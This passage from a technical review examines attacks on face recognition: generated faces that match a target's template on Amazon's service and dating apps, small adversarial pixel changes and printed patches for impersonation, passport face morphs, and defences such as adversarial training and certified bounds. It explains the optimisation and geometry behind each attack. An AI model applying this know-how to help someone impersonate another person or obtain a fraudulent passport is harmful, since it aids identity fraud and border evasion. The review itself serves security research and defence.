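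An attribute subsphere is a harder case because the target is chosen to lack the attribute and so may be unusually far from it. Kim and colleagues show 20 generated faces for two targets. The cosines range from 0.45 to 0.68, all above the predicted 0.44 even after the generator's own error. But published examples tend to be good ones, so the success rates are better evidence.

### Results on a commercial service

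Amazon sells a face comparison service that returns a confidence score between 0 and 100. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends at least 99 for law enforcement. Kim and colleagues had no access to the network behind the service, but they could use 100 of its scores for each target. They counted a generated face as a success only if it matched the target and Amazon's software classified it as the chosen gender. Every target photograph showed a person of the other gender, so the first row below covers male-looking faces generated to match photographs of women.

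| Target photographs | Generator | Chosen gender | Success at 80 | Success at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | NbNet | Male | 93.87% | 13.70% |
| FairFace | NbNet | Female | 91.00% | 12.33% |
| FairFace | Arc2Face | Male | 84.46% | 3.27% |
| FairFace | Arc2Face | Female | 71.23% | 2.15% |
| LFW | NbNet | Male | 91.45% | 5.95% |
| LFW | NbNet | Female | 86.46% | 4.51% |

The older, blurrier generator did better than the sharp one in every comparison. Match rates and picture quality are separate achievements.

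The scores mattered a great deal. Without them, the researchers had to rely on their own recognition network matching the same faces as Amazon's. On LFW this worked for 48% of the male faces and 24% of the female faces at the default threshold. On FairFace it worked for essentially none. More than three quarters of the people in FairFace are not white, while white faces make up more than three quarters of LFW and of a widely used public training set. The researchers conclude that two networks can give considerably different results for faces unlike those they were trained on.

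In a further test with photographs of 500 celebrities, between 92.0% and 99.2% of the faces succeeded at the default threshold, depending on the chosen gender or race, and between 8.6% and 41.0% succeeded at a threshold of 99. Kim and colleagues report one set of results for the photographs they used to make the faces and another for different photographs of the same celebrities. All 22 percentages are identical in the two sets. This is very unlikely to happen with real photographs, so one set is probably a copying error, and the test can't show how well such a face matches other pictures of the target.

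They also report earning verification badges on Bumble, Badoo and, with partial success, Tinder, using profile pictures generated from their own selfies. This repeats Sarda's earlier demonstration, but with a method that lets them choose the face's gender in advance. They give no counts.

### How different the faces look

Kim and colleagues describe the faces they generated as "visually distinct" from the target, but they judged this with classifiers and report no test with human raters. For the open networks, they used a classifier trained on FairFace that correctly predicts between 93.7% and 96.9% of that dataset's labels. For Amazon's service, they used Amazon's own software.

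This is still an improvement on Sarda's measure, which she calculated from the same embedding that decided the match. A gender classifier's result can conflict with the matcher's, and here it did thousands of times. But the classifier only distinguishes men from women, and what matters is whether people would take the two pictures for the same person. A generated man who could pass for the woman's brother would count as a success, and so would an androgynous face that only just crossed the classifier's boundary. With so many successes, it is very likely that many of the faces would strike people as somebody else, though nobody has measured how many.

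The evidence for the attribute subspheres is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They conclude that the conjecture "is indeed true" after looking at grids of blended faces, but each grid blends only a few of the main directions. A hundred directions form 4,950 pairs, and a typical point on the subsphere mixes all hundred, with positive and negative weights, so a person could inspect only a tiny fraction of the subsphere.

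The success rates are a better test because they involve thousands of such mixtures. In the white-box experiment on LFW with NbNet, practically all of the faces projected onto the Asian subsphere matched their targets, but only 83% both matched and were classified as Asian. The corresponding combined rate was 99.7% for the white subsphere and 95.8% for the male one. The subspheres are therefore a good approximation, but better for some attributes than others. Nearly all of the failures in this experiment were faces that matched their targets but were not classified as having the intended attribute.

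### Whether a stricter threshold helps

One objection is that a system for serious purposes wouldn't use a cosine of 0.342 as its threshold. The formula k = dτ² supports this objection, since raising the threshold to 0.52 increases the required number of dimensions from 60 to 138. A projection onto 100 dimensions, with its typical cosine of 0.44, would then usually fail to match. The fall from 93.87% to 13.70% on Amazon's service is also consistent with the objection.

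*Breaking High Confidence* takes up this case. It shares two authors with the 2025 paper and examines an earlier attack by the same laboratory, which also used 100 scores per target but made no attempt to choose the face's gender or race. At a threshold meant to represent an FMR of 1 in a million, only about 0.2% of that attack's faces matched. The researchers wanted to know where the similarity was being lost, so they removed the sources of error one at a time:

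| What still lowers the similarity | Average cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the two networks, projection, generator error | 0.33 |
| Projection and generator error | 0.46 |
| Projection alone | 0.53 |
| Projection alone, onto the best 100 dimensions | 0.64 |

Evenly spread targets would have an average cosine of 0.44 in both of the last two rows. Real faces averaged 0.53, and 0.64 when PCA selected the 100 directions along which faces vary most. With PCA, more than 97% of the targets exceeded the strict threshold, while the formula for evenly spread points predicts fewer than 1%.

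The formula gives the wrong answer because face embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. If they varied equally in all 512, any 100 directions would hold about 20% of the squared length, but the best 100 hold at least 41%. Most of what distinguishes one face from another lies in a minority of the directions, so a projection that keeps those directions loses much less than k/d suggests.

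On Amazon's service, with NbNet as the generator, choosing the directions by PCA raised the match rate on LFW at a confidence of 99 from 0.33% to 46.68%. With SPNet and a correction for the disagreement between networks, the match rate reached 92.80% on LFW, and 95.24% and 96.87% on two other sets of photographs. Arc2Face, which makes more realistic pictures, reached 53.92% on LFW.

Some networks bunch their embeddings more than others, and the generated faces generally match more often on those networks. A measure of bunching is the length of the part of an embedding that lies outside the 100 directions. This length would average 0.90 for evenly spread points, and lower values mean more bunching. It averaged 0.69 and 0.73 for two open networks, SphereFace-R and TopoFR, and between 85% and 89% of the generated faces matched at the strictest threshold. For the researchers' own ArcFace network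 it averaged 0.79, and 77% matched, even though this was the only network to which they had full access. For a network trained to spread its embeddings out, it averaged 0.83, and 41% matched.

A strict threshold also rejects genuine users, and it may well reject them before it rejects generated faces. The next table compares how another real photograph of the person and a face generated to match score against the same enrolled photograph. AgeDB consists of pairs of photographs taken at different ages.

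| Network | Estimated FMR | Cosine threshold | LFW, real | LFW, generated | AgeDB, real | AgeDB, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1 in 100,000 | 0.310 | 99.6% | 100% | 93.4% | 100% |
| ArcFace | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.542 | 94.5% | 76.8% | 34.2% | 87.0% |
| ViT-KPRPE | 1 in 100,000 | 0.301 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 91.8% | 99.9% |
| ViT-KPRPE | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.520 | 95.4% | 32.6% | 32.0% | 50.3% |
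| TopoFR | 1 in 100,000 | 0.346 | 99.6% | 100% | 92.8% | 100% |
| TopoFR | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.522 | 97.2% | 89.3% | 58.6% | 93.5% |

On AgeDB, the generated face matched more often than the real person in every row. A generator can target the enrolled embedding, but a user who has aged ten years can't change her face to match it. On LFW, the real person matched more often at the strictest threshold, by a wide margin against ViT-KPRPE. Raising the threshold therefore helps somewhat when users can supply a recent, good photograph.

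The thresholds labelled 1 in a million look suspiciously high, however. For ArcFace, each tenfold reduction in the FMR from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 raises the threshold by about 0.06. The next reduction, to 1 in a million, raises it by 0.23, and the other networks show a similar jump. The researchers estimated these thresholds from samples of 4,096 people with one photograph each, which gives about 8.4 million pairs, and roughly eight of those pairs determine the threshold at 1 in a million. A handful of people who appear in the dataset under two names could produce the jump. If that is the cause, the real threshold for ArcFace is probably closer to 0.37, and both real users and the generated faces would be accepted much more often than the table suggests.

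These results don't show that someone can choose the gender of a generated face and still get a match at the strict thresholds. The directions in *Breaking High Confidence* came from a general collection of faces, and the researchers counted only matches. They write that the generated faces "barely resemble" the targets, but they report no human raters either, so this is their own impression. Restricting the directions to a single attribute should reduce similarity somewhat. The best figures for chosen attributes at a confidence of 99 are still the 8.6% to 41.0% from the celebrity photographs, obtained before the later improvements.

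Training a network differently seems to help more than changing the threshold of an existing one. Kim and colleagues trained a prototype to place photographs of the same person closer together, so that it can use a higher threshold. Generated faces that matched 96.7% to 100% of the time on two ordinary networks matched 2.5% to 15.5% of the time on the prototype. The improved 2026 attack succeeded against this kind of network in only 0.13% of cases at the strictest threshold.

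In both tests the attackers used a conventional ArcFace network, which arranges faces differently from the prototype. The low rates may mean that the prototype's acceptance regions contain few different-looking faces, or only that attacks based on another network don't find them. Inverting the prototype's own embeddings would help to show which explanation is right, but neither paper does that.

Services can also stop returning scores or add noise to them. This would remove the information that was decisive on FairFace, although *Breaking High Confidence* notes that insiders could still read the raw values. Neither measure would change the acceptance regions, and someone who already has the template doesn't need the scores.

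## Small pixel changes that move a face to another person's embedding

A generated face is a new picture. Someone can also start from an existing photograph of person A and change its pixels so slightly that people still see A, while the embedding moves inside person B's acceptance region. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. In general form, they look for a change δ to the image x that solves

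minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖² subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i

where f is the recognition network, t is B's template and ε limits how far any colour value may move. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 10 none of them changes by more than about 4% of the range. Some studies limit the total length ‖δ‖ instead. The target t can also be a point between several people's templates.

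The embedding of A's photograph only has to come within the threshold angle of t. Two strangers' embeddings are usually close to a right angle apart, so at a threshold of 69 degrees A's embedding has to turn by only about 21 degrees, and it may well still match A afterwards.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose that, close to one particular photograph of A, the cosine similarity s with B's template depends linearly on the 37,632 colour values of the aligned crop:

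s(x + δ) = s(x) + w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

The weight wᵢ is the amount by which the similarity rises when colour value i goes up by one level. Let every weight be 0.00001 in size, some positive and some negative. Changing a single value by one level then does practically nothing. But if every value goes up by one level where its weight is positive and down by one where it is negative, all the contributions have the same sign, and the similarity rises by

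37,632 × 0.00001 = 0.376

If the photograph's similarity to the other person's embedding started at 0.05, it is now 0.43, which passes a threshold of 0.36. No colour value has changed by more than one level, so nobody would see the difference.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because most of the contributions cancel. The typical total is √37,632 × 0.00001, or 0.0019. Noise would have to be about 160 levels strong to gain the missing 0.31, which would hide the face. A network can therefore work despite grain and compression but fail on a far weaker change in a chosen direction. Choosing the direction makes the change √n times as effective, here 194 times, and this advantage grows with the number of pixels.

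The weights in this example are the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels. Anyone with white-box access can compute this gradient with software used to train networks. A real network isn't linear, so its gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, therefore takes repeated small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming any change that exceeds the limit.

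Real networks seem to be about as sensitive as the invented one. Kim and colleagues altered photographs with 20 steps of PGD, aiming only to stop them from matching the person shown. With the total length of the change limited to 0.75, 99.8% of attempts succeeded. If their colour values run from 0 to 1, that limit allows an average change of about one level out of 256.

### From matching features to printed glasses

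Research on adversarial examples began with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. In 2015, Sabour and colleagues altered images so that a network's internal features for them resembled those of a quite different image they had chosen. Their method needed a slow optimiser, as Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) note in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, and this limited its use.

A change of one level in 256 is also hard to produce in front of a camera, because the camera's own errors are larger. Sharif and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by using printed eyeglass frames. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues cite this as an early physical attack in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (2025). The frames change only a small part of the face, but their colours can be as strong as the wearer likes. People can see the glasses and still recognise the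 wearer.

Rozsa and colleagues asked whether a system that compares embeddings is safer than an end-to-end classifier built on the same network. They used VGG Face, a network trained to identify 2,622 people, and made a template for each person by averaging the embeddings of up to 50 photographs. They then took one photograph of each of 12 "adversaries", six of whom were among the 2,622, and tried to alter it to match each other person's template in turn. They counted an attempt as a failure if it needed more than 500 steps, because longer runs left highly visible changes.

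The next table covers the six adversaries from outside the list. Visual similarity is an automatic score of how closely the altered picture's structure matches the original's, where 1 means no difference.

| System | What the method adjusted | Success | Average visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end classifier | Its class output | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| End-to-end classifier | The embedding | 98.3% | 0.987 |
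| Embeddings, straight-line distance | The embedding | 100% | 0.990 |
| Embeddings, cosine distance | The embedding | 100% | 0.992 |

Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems using embeddings are easier to attack, but the evidence is weaker than the table makes it look, because an attack had to achieve different things on the two kinds of system. To fool the classifier, a photograph had to score higher for the target than for everyone else on the list. To fool the embedding systems, it only had to cross a threshold with an FMR of 1 in 1,000, at which two or three of the 2,622 targets would match an unaltered photograph anyway. The failed attacks on the classifier also involved largely the same 40-odd targets for every adversary, and Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble recognising these people in the first place. The experiment does show that removing the classifier's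 last layer gives no protection.

Photographs of distinctive faces needed more visible changes than average ones. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that this is because an average face starts out closer to everyone else's.

### White-box success and transfer

With white-box access, success rates have been near 100% for a decade, so we can no longer learn much about a system from them. An outsider usually doesn't have the weights of the network under attack, so he has to compute the change on his own network, called a surrogate, and hope that it transfers to the target.

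*Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2024) measured this for changes that pull one person's photograph towards a chosen target. The surrogate was a small network called MobileFace, no colour value changed by more than 10 levels, and each attacked network's threshold gave an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The new method optimised each change against many versions of the surrogate, saved at different stages of training, rather than against a single one. Some versions had started from trained weights and others from random ones.

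| Network attacked | Best of eight earlier methods | New method | New method, network trained to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 97.3% | 98.2% | 66.4% |
| FaceNet | 32.9% | 90.8% | 42.6% |
| IR152 | 18.4% | 67.7% | 55.4% |

Even the older methods transferred well to IRSE50 and badly to the other two networks, so a transfer rate depends on the pair of networks as well as the attack. It also depends on the photographs. In the PGD test by Kim and colleagues, the change worked on 99.8% of photographs in the white-box setting. It carried over to a second system for 87.6% of photographs from LFW but only 5.3% of those from FairFace.

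Success rates also have to be compared with how often the unaltered photographs already match their targets. *Adv-TGD* (2026), which tests an impersonation method on four networks, reports an average match rate of 4.31% before any alteration, and 13.60% for one combination of network and dataset. Under such conditions, a 5% success rate would be little or no improvement over leaving the photographs unaltered.

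Visible patches, the successors of the eyeglass frames, do less well at impersonation. In *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification* (2026), patches produced a match with the chosen person in 54% of trials on a ResNet50 network and 27% on FaceNet, compared with 9.1% for an earlier method based on glasses and 4.7% for one based on a hat. The ResNet50 figure overstates the patch's effect, because that network already gave the wearer and the target an average similarity of 66% without the patch, which had to add only 11 points. On FaceNet, the patch raised the similarity from 18% to 48%.

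Preventing a match is easier than creating a match with a particular person. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch solely to keep the wearer from being recognised. They used about 10,000 similarity scores from an ArcFace model and had no access to its weights. The patch disrupted recognition in physical tests and also worked on a FaceNet model that they had not used to design it.

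The error rates in NIST's public evaluations don't account for these pixel changes. Tremoço and colleagues point out that NIST tests the detection of masks and similar objects but doesn't explicitly address adversarial examples. Their own competition tested these, with 220,000 impersonation attempts in its private test set.

### Why networks respond to changes that people ignore

The arithmetic above explains how a network's weights can let a small change have a large effect, but not why training produces such weights. Researchers have proposed several answers.

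Faces may contain faint patterns, in skin texture or fine shading, that help to tell people apart even though human observers don't use them. A change that imitates B's patterns would then alter information the network is right to use. If so, other networks trained on similar photographs should respond to the same change, and a network that learned to ignore the patterns should become less accurate.

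Another possibility is that the sensitivity is left over from before training. The training photographs hardly vary in many of the 37,632 directions, so training doesn't push the network's response in those directions towards zero. The remaining response would depend on the random starting weights and the architecture. Pixel changes that work on one network should then work poorly on others, and removing the sensitivity should reduce accuracy only slightly.

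A third possible explanation is that the altered image lies outside the set of natural images, where the network's output never had any meaning. If so, an alteration that still looks natural should do no harm, and removing the unnatural part of an image should restore the right answer.

In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that they would stop matching other photographs of the same person. They adjusted the internal code of a face generator, StyleGAN3, which produced slight differences in age, pose or lighting. At medium strength, the share of LFW pairs that each of seven networks accepted fell from at least 99.1% to between 69.4% and 78.7%. Removing noise from the altered pictures recovered at most 6 percentage points. Noise removal recovered up to 36.6 points against an older method, which the researchers found had mixed invisible pixel noise with its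 visible edits.

So a network can fail on an image that looks like a normal photograph and contains little or no hidden noise. The explanation based on unnatural images can't account for this, though it may still be right about pixel noise. Training a network on noisy pictures changed its resistance to the generator's edits by only about 1 point, which suggests that the two weaknesses are largely separate. But with the strongest edits, where acceptance fell as low as 39.5%, people also found it much harder to match the faces, so some of those failures may be reasonable responses to a changed appearance. Shapira and colleagues tested only whether matches disappear, which is a different task from moving a face into a particular stranger's acceptance region.

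The transfer results give some support to both explanations, useful patterns and leftover sensitivity. Changes computed on one network often fail on another, as the leftover explanation predicts, but a change that works on many versions of a surrogate also works on FaceNet nine times out of ten. Networks seem to share some sensitivities but not others. Two networks may have learned the same fine patterns for the mostly white faces in their training sets and respond more arbitrarily to other faces. This would explain the gap between LFW and FairFace, but it is a guess from one comparison. Similar architectures can also cause networks to share a sensitivity that carries no information about identity.

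A more direct test would be to alter photographs until they match other people, label them with those people's names, and train a new network only on these photographs. If the new network could recognise people in unaltered photographs, the alterations must have contained real information about identity. None of these face studies reports such a test.

### Training on altered faces

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered photographs to the training set, labelled with their true identities, so that the network learns to place them near the same person's other photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) reports that this makes ArcFace and CosFace models harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images, because it distorts the arrangement of the embeddings. Some methods add a term to the loss to balance robustness and accuracy.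 FaceGuard uses a separate module to detect or clean altered images, without changing the network.

Other fields have measured the loss of accuracy more thoroughly. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares classifiers of everyday objects trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels. They correctly labelled 50% to 84% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 26% to 64% of altered ones. The reference model correctly labelled 93.58% of the ordinary photographs. Place recognition is closer to face verification because it also compares embeddings. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), plain adversarial training lowered two models' accuracy on ordinary images by more than 5 points at every stage. A modified version lowered it by 4.6 and 4.7 points, and the models got 47.3% and 55.3% of altered images right. With plain training they eventually got 56.1%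 and 58.3% right, but lost about three times as much accuracy on ordinary images.

Shapira and colleagues report no such loss for faces. They trained two networks on ordinary photographs, photographs edited by the generator, and edited photographs with added pixel noise. The ResNet network's accuracy on ordinary LFW pairs rose from 99.1% to 99.5%. Its accuracy on altered pairs rose from 70.8% to 84.3% at medium strength and from 39.5% to 50.7% at the greatest strength.

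However, the LFW test had only 216 pairs, so the rise from 99.1% to 99.5% is a single pair. The test could hardly have detected a small loss of accuracy, because 214 pairs were already correct and the FMR was a lenient 1 in 100. On a second dataset of 156 pairs, the gain at the greatest strength was also one pair, from 34.6% to 35.3%.

Much of the protection from adversarial training depends on what the attacker knows. Against the older method at its strongest, the other network, RepVGG, accepted 38.0% of altered LFW pairs before the training. Afterwards it accepted 88.9% if the attacker had computed the changes on the undefended network, but only 50.0% if the attacker had the defended network's weights. In the transfer experiments with a chosen target, adversarial training also reduced the attack's success without preventing it. The new method still succeeded between 42.6% and 71.6% of the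 time against networks trained to resist, including a version of MobileFace.

### Certified bounds

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, since a better search may find a change that the earlier one missed. A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the decision for a given image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks that provide one by design. They limit how much the output can vary with the input, and the usual condition, called 1-Lipschitz, is

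‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all images x and y

Certificates for classifiers rely on the scores for a fixed list of classes, which face verification doesn't have. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition* that the 1-Lipschitz condition is still sufficient for a certificate, and that the certified size of pixel change is proportional to the length of the feature vector before the network scales it to length one.

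A simplified version of the argument shows where the length comes in. Let g(x) be that unscaled vector and r its length. If the pixels change by a total of ρ, then g(x) moves by at most ρ, and the largest angle it can turn through is arcsin(ρ/r). Now suppose the embedding lies an angle γ outside the acceptance region, with γ below 90 degrees. No change can bring it inside as long as

ρ < r sin γ

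For a stranger at a right angle to the template and a threshold of 69 degrees, γ is 21 degrees and sin γ is 0.36. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and r is 1, the certificate covers changes up to a length of 0.36, or about half a level in each of the 37,632 values. If r is 10, it covers nearly five levels per value.

Paik and colleagues found that applying a training method to typical face recognition systems gives a very small bound, probably because losses such as ArcFace depend only on the vector's direction, so training doesn't push the network to make the vector longer. They propose a different training method that produces larger bounds.

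Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain a certificate. It runs many noisy copies of an image through the network and averages the outputs, and this average changes only slowly as the image changes. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derived such a certificate for embeddings of length one, although not for faces. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certification by smoothing requires running the network thousands to tens of thousands of times per image and leaves a chance, typically below 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong.

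These certificates cover faint changes spread over the picture, and a pair of glasses changes it far more than they allow. If the frames cover 5% of the crop and change each value there by 100 levels, the total change has a length of about 17, compared with 3.6 in the more generous example. A certificate also holds for wrong decisions. If a generated face already lies well inside someone's acceptance region, the certificate guarantees only that small changes won't get it rejected.

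A service might add a second model that judges whether two pictures look alike to people. Ghazanfari and colleagues (2024) showed in *LipSim* that leading models of this kind are also vulnerable to adversarial changes, and they built a 1-Lipschitz version with its own robustness certificate.

### The same change as a privacy filter

A privacy filter moves a photograph's embedding away from those of the person's other photographs, so that someone who photographs a stranger in the street can't use the picture to find the stranger's social media profile. One such filter, Fawkes, had nearly a million downloads shortly after its release.

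In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) trained filters that imitate popular Instagram effects while lowering the filtered photograph's similarity to the original. They trained one version of each filter against ArcFace alone and another against ArcFace and VGGFace2 together. They did not use FaceNet to train either version. The table gives the share of filtered photographs that still matched their originals.

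| Filter | ArcFace | VGGFace2 | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, strongest setting | 86.4% | 99.7% | 51.9% |
| LowKey, another earlier tool | 97.4% | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| "Dogpatch", trained against ArcFace | 0.6% | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| "Dogpatch", trained against both | 8.7% | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| "Moon", trained against ArcFace | 0.8% | 99.6% | 87.4% |
| "Moon", trained against both | 1.1% | 7.7% | 9.6% |

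A filter trained against one network is nearly useless against the others, while training against two also helps with a third. Transfer to other networks matters more for these filters than for impersonation, where fooling one system once is enough, because a filtered photograph has to work against every network that anyone may run on it, including networks trained years later.

The 630 participants in a study generally found the new filters more acceptable than Fawkes and LowKey. They gave the highest rating to "Moon", which turns the picture black and white, even though it changes the photograph's appearance the most. But they saw only the versions trained against ArcFace alone, so the study doesn't show that people would accept the versions that protect better. The protection is weaker when both photographs in a comparison have the same filter. The networks that Shapira and colleagues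 trained on altered faces could still recognise many people whose photographs had been edited with a face generator to prevent recognition.

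## One photograph that matches two people

A morph is an image made to match two people, usually so that both can use the same passport. Suppose a man wanted by the police has a friend with a clean record who looks somewhat like him. They blend their faces into one picture, and the friend submits it with his own passport application. The picture looks enough like the friend that the official issues a genuine passport. The wanted man then takes the passport to an automated border gate, where the system compares the stored picture with his face and finds a match.

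*The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) was the first paper in the academic literature to describe this trick, according to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide from NIST. Researchers call the friend the accomplice and the other traveller the criminal.

The trick works where applicants supply their own photographs. As Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021) note in *Worst-Case Morphs*, many countries accept a printed photograph from the applicant, and some, such as Ireland and Estonia, accept an upload. Nobody knows how many passports contain a morph. Ngan and Grother write that the known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration checks, and cite reports of cases in Slovenia and of activists who got a photomontage into a passport.

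People are a weak safeguard against morphs. David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde described a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two thirds of evenly blended morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Telling them about morphs beforehand improved the result by only 10 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*.

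### The point halfway between two faces

Let u and v be the embeddings of the accomplice and the criminal, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. Kelly and colleagues define the worst case for a system as the embedding z that keeps the larger of its two angles, to u and to v, as small as possible. On a sphere, a detour through z can't be shorter than the direct route from u to v:

∠(z, u) + ∠(z, v) ≥ θ

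At least one of the two angles is therefore θ/2 or more. The midpoint achieves exactly θ/2 for both:

m = (u + v) / ‖u + v‖

Since ‖u + v‖² = 2 + 2 cos θ, its cosine similarity to either person is

m · u = (1 + cos θ) / √(2 + 2 cos θ) = √((1 + cos θ)/2) = cos(θ/2)

If two people's embeddings are at a right angle, the midpoint is 45 degrees from each, a cosine of 0.71. A system with a threshold of 69 degrees accepts the midpoint as a match for both people, with 24 degrees to spare. It would do the same for any two people whose embeddings are up to 138 degrees apart, and two strangers' embeddings are practically never that far apart.

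A morph doesn't have to lie midway between the two people's embeddings. If those embeddings are perpendicular, every point on the arc between them that is 21 to 69 degrees from the accomplice matches both people at this threshold. Forgers can therefore make the picture look more like the accomplice, to satisfy the passport official. Di Domenico, Borghi and colleagues (2024) report in *Dealing with Subject Similarity in Differential Morphing Attack Detection* that forgers typically give the criminal a weight of only 0.3. If the embeddings mixed in the same proportions as the faces, which is only roughly true, the morph would lie 23 degrees from the accomplice and 67 degrees from the criminal. It would still match both, though it would only barely match the criminal.

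### What a strict enough threshold would cost

To exclude the midpoint, the threshold angle must be below θ/2, half the angle between the two people's embeddings. If the embeddings are at a right angle, that is 45 degrees, so the cosine threshold must be above 0.71. Accomplices tend to resemble criminals, however, and if their embeddings are only 70 degrees apart, the threshold must be below 35 degrees, which is a cosine above 0.82.

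Raising the threshold to 0.71 would also reject more honest users. At the strictest thresholds in *Breaking High Confidence*, cosines of 0.52 to 0.54, three networks rejected between 41% and 68% of the genuine pairs in AgeDB. If those pairs' scores follow a normal distribution, each network's acceptance rates at the two thresholds given earlier imply that 86% to 98% of the pairs would fail at 0.71. The networks rejected far fewer genuine pairs in LFW, but the LFW scores are too far from a normal distribution for the same estimate.

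That is the price of a guarantee, and a border agency might settle for less. The gate compares the morph with a new photograph of the criminal, not with the one that went into the blend. Let c be the cosine between these two photographs. If they differ in a direction unrelated to the accomplice's face, the new photograph's similarity to the midpoint is

c × cos(θ/2)

or 0.71c for two people at a right angle. An honest traveller whose photographs differ by the same amount scores c. Whether a threshold can separate the two groups therefore depends on how much genuine scores vary. If they all lay between 0.70 and 0.90, the morphs would score between 0.49 and 0.64, and a threshold of 0.67 would separate them perfectly. With ArcFace's scores on AgeDB, again treated as normally distributed, a threshold of 0.41 would turn away about a quarter of honest users and still let through about a quarter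 of criminals carrying a perfect midpoint morph.

Results on better-matched photographs are more encouraging. *Face Re-morphing* (Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki, 2026) tested how well plain cosine similarity separates morphs from honest documents, averaging over four recent networks. On FEI Morph, which has 400 honest comparisons and 28,000 in which a criminal uses a morph, a threshold that failed 1.7% of honest travellers also passed 1.7% of criminals. With accomplices in place of criminals, the two error rates were equal at 15%.

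Real border systems instead set the threshold from the false match rate (FMR). A better network separates strangers more cleanly, so the same FMR permits a looser threshold, but the midpoint between two people whose vectors are at a right angle is still 45 degrees from each. This may help explain a result that Mei Ngan of NIST presented in May 2026. Over seven years, the algorithms of five leading developers had become far more accurate, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all (Biometric Update, *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*).

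### Making an image that lands there

The usual way to make a morph is to find matching points on two faces, such as the corners of the eyes, then warp both faces to an average shape and blend the pixels. This method, called landmark morphing, doesn't use a recognition network. Kelly and colleagues instead started from the midpoint between the two faces' embeddings and trained a decoder, a generator like those used for template inversion, to produce an image that maps to that midpoint.

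They also chose whom the image should look like, since the midpoint doesn't dictate an average-looking face. Let x₁ be the accomplice's photograph and x the decoder's output. In simplified form, training minimises

‖x − x₁‖² + 0.1 × ∠(f(x), m)

where f is the recognition network. The left-hand term rewards pixels that resemble the accomplice's photograph, and the right-hand term rewards an embedding near the midpoint. The two can both be small because so many different pictures share each embedding. A helper network supplies the decoder with the details that the embedding leaves out. Swapping the roles of the two photographs gives a picture that looks like the criminal instead.

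The result is much like an adversarial example, but the decoder learns the task once and can then process new pairs without a separate search for each.

Kelly and colleagues trained the decoder on 18,143 photographs against MobileFaceNet, a small recognition network. They tested it on 506 pairs of similar-looking people who were not in the training set. They counted a morph as successful only if it matched both people at a threshold with an FMR below 0.1%. They also tried refining each image by adjusting the decoder's input embedding in 200 small steps to bring the output closer to the midpoint.

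| Recognition network | Landmark morphs | Morphs from a generative adversarial network | Decoder | Decoder, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet (white-box) | 97.3% | 96.3% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16 (black-box) | 63.0% | 65.0% | 33.6% | 43.1% |
| ArcFace (black-box) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 47.9% | 61.1% |

Kelly and colleagues also tested the exact midpoint between each pair's feature vectors, without making an image. The midpoint matched both people for every pair on all three networks. VGG16 and ArcFace therefore have the same weakness in principle, and their lower rates reflect the difficulty of making an image that exploits it without access to their weights.

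Landmark morphs probably transfer better to other networks because they contain visible features of both people, which any competent face recognition network will respond to. The decoder's picture shows the features of one person, and whatever makes it match the other is partly specific to MobileFaceNet. Refining the picture for more than 200 steps kept improving the match on MobileFaceNet but not on the other two networks. Kelly and colleagues suggest optimising for several networks at once.

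The paper used no human raters, so its only evidence that the pictures look like one contributor is the pixel term and a few printed examples. It also doesn't report how often an unaltered photograph of one person already matched the other. Such matches would be more common than the FMR suggests for pairs chosen because they look alike, and would account for some of the successes on the unseen networks.

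### Training the network on morphs

Every pair of embeddings has a midpoint, however the model is trained. Training can only change which pictures map to it. Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025) try to do this in *MorphGuard* by adding morphs to the training photographs.

An ordinary classification loss needs one correct name for each picture, but a morph has two. Medvedev and Gonçalves therefore split the people in the training set into two groups, always blend one person from each, and give the network two classification layers. For a morph of Anna and Clara, the correct answer is Anna in one layer and Clara in the other. Each layer pushes the morph's feature vector towards one woman and away from the other, and the researchers expect it to end up away from both. They also give morphs a different margin from ordinary photographs. They include blends of two photographs of the same person, labelled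 with that person's name, so that the network doesn't just learn to spot traces of the blending software.

The researchers tested six kinds of morph. With the threshold set to reject 1% of honest users, 82.4% to 88.6% of morphs matched both people when the margins were equal, and 79.9% to 87.7% did with their preferred margin. They also looked for the threshold that minimised the share of morphs accepted plus the share of honest users rejected. The smallest sum was 20.5% to 26.3% with equal margins and 17.9% to 23.7% with the preferred margin.

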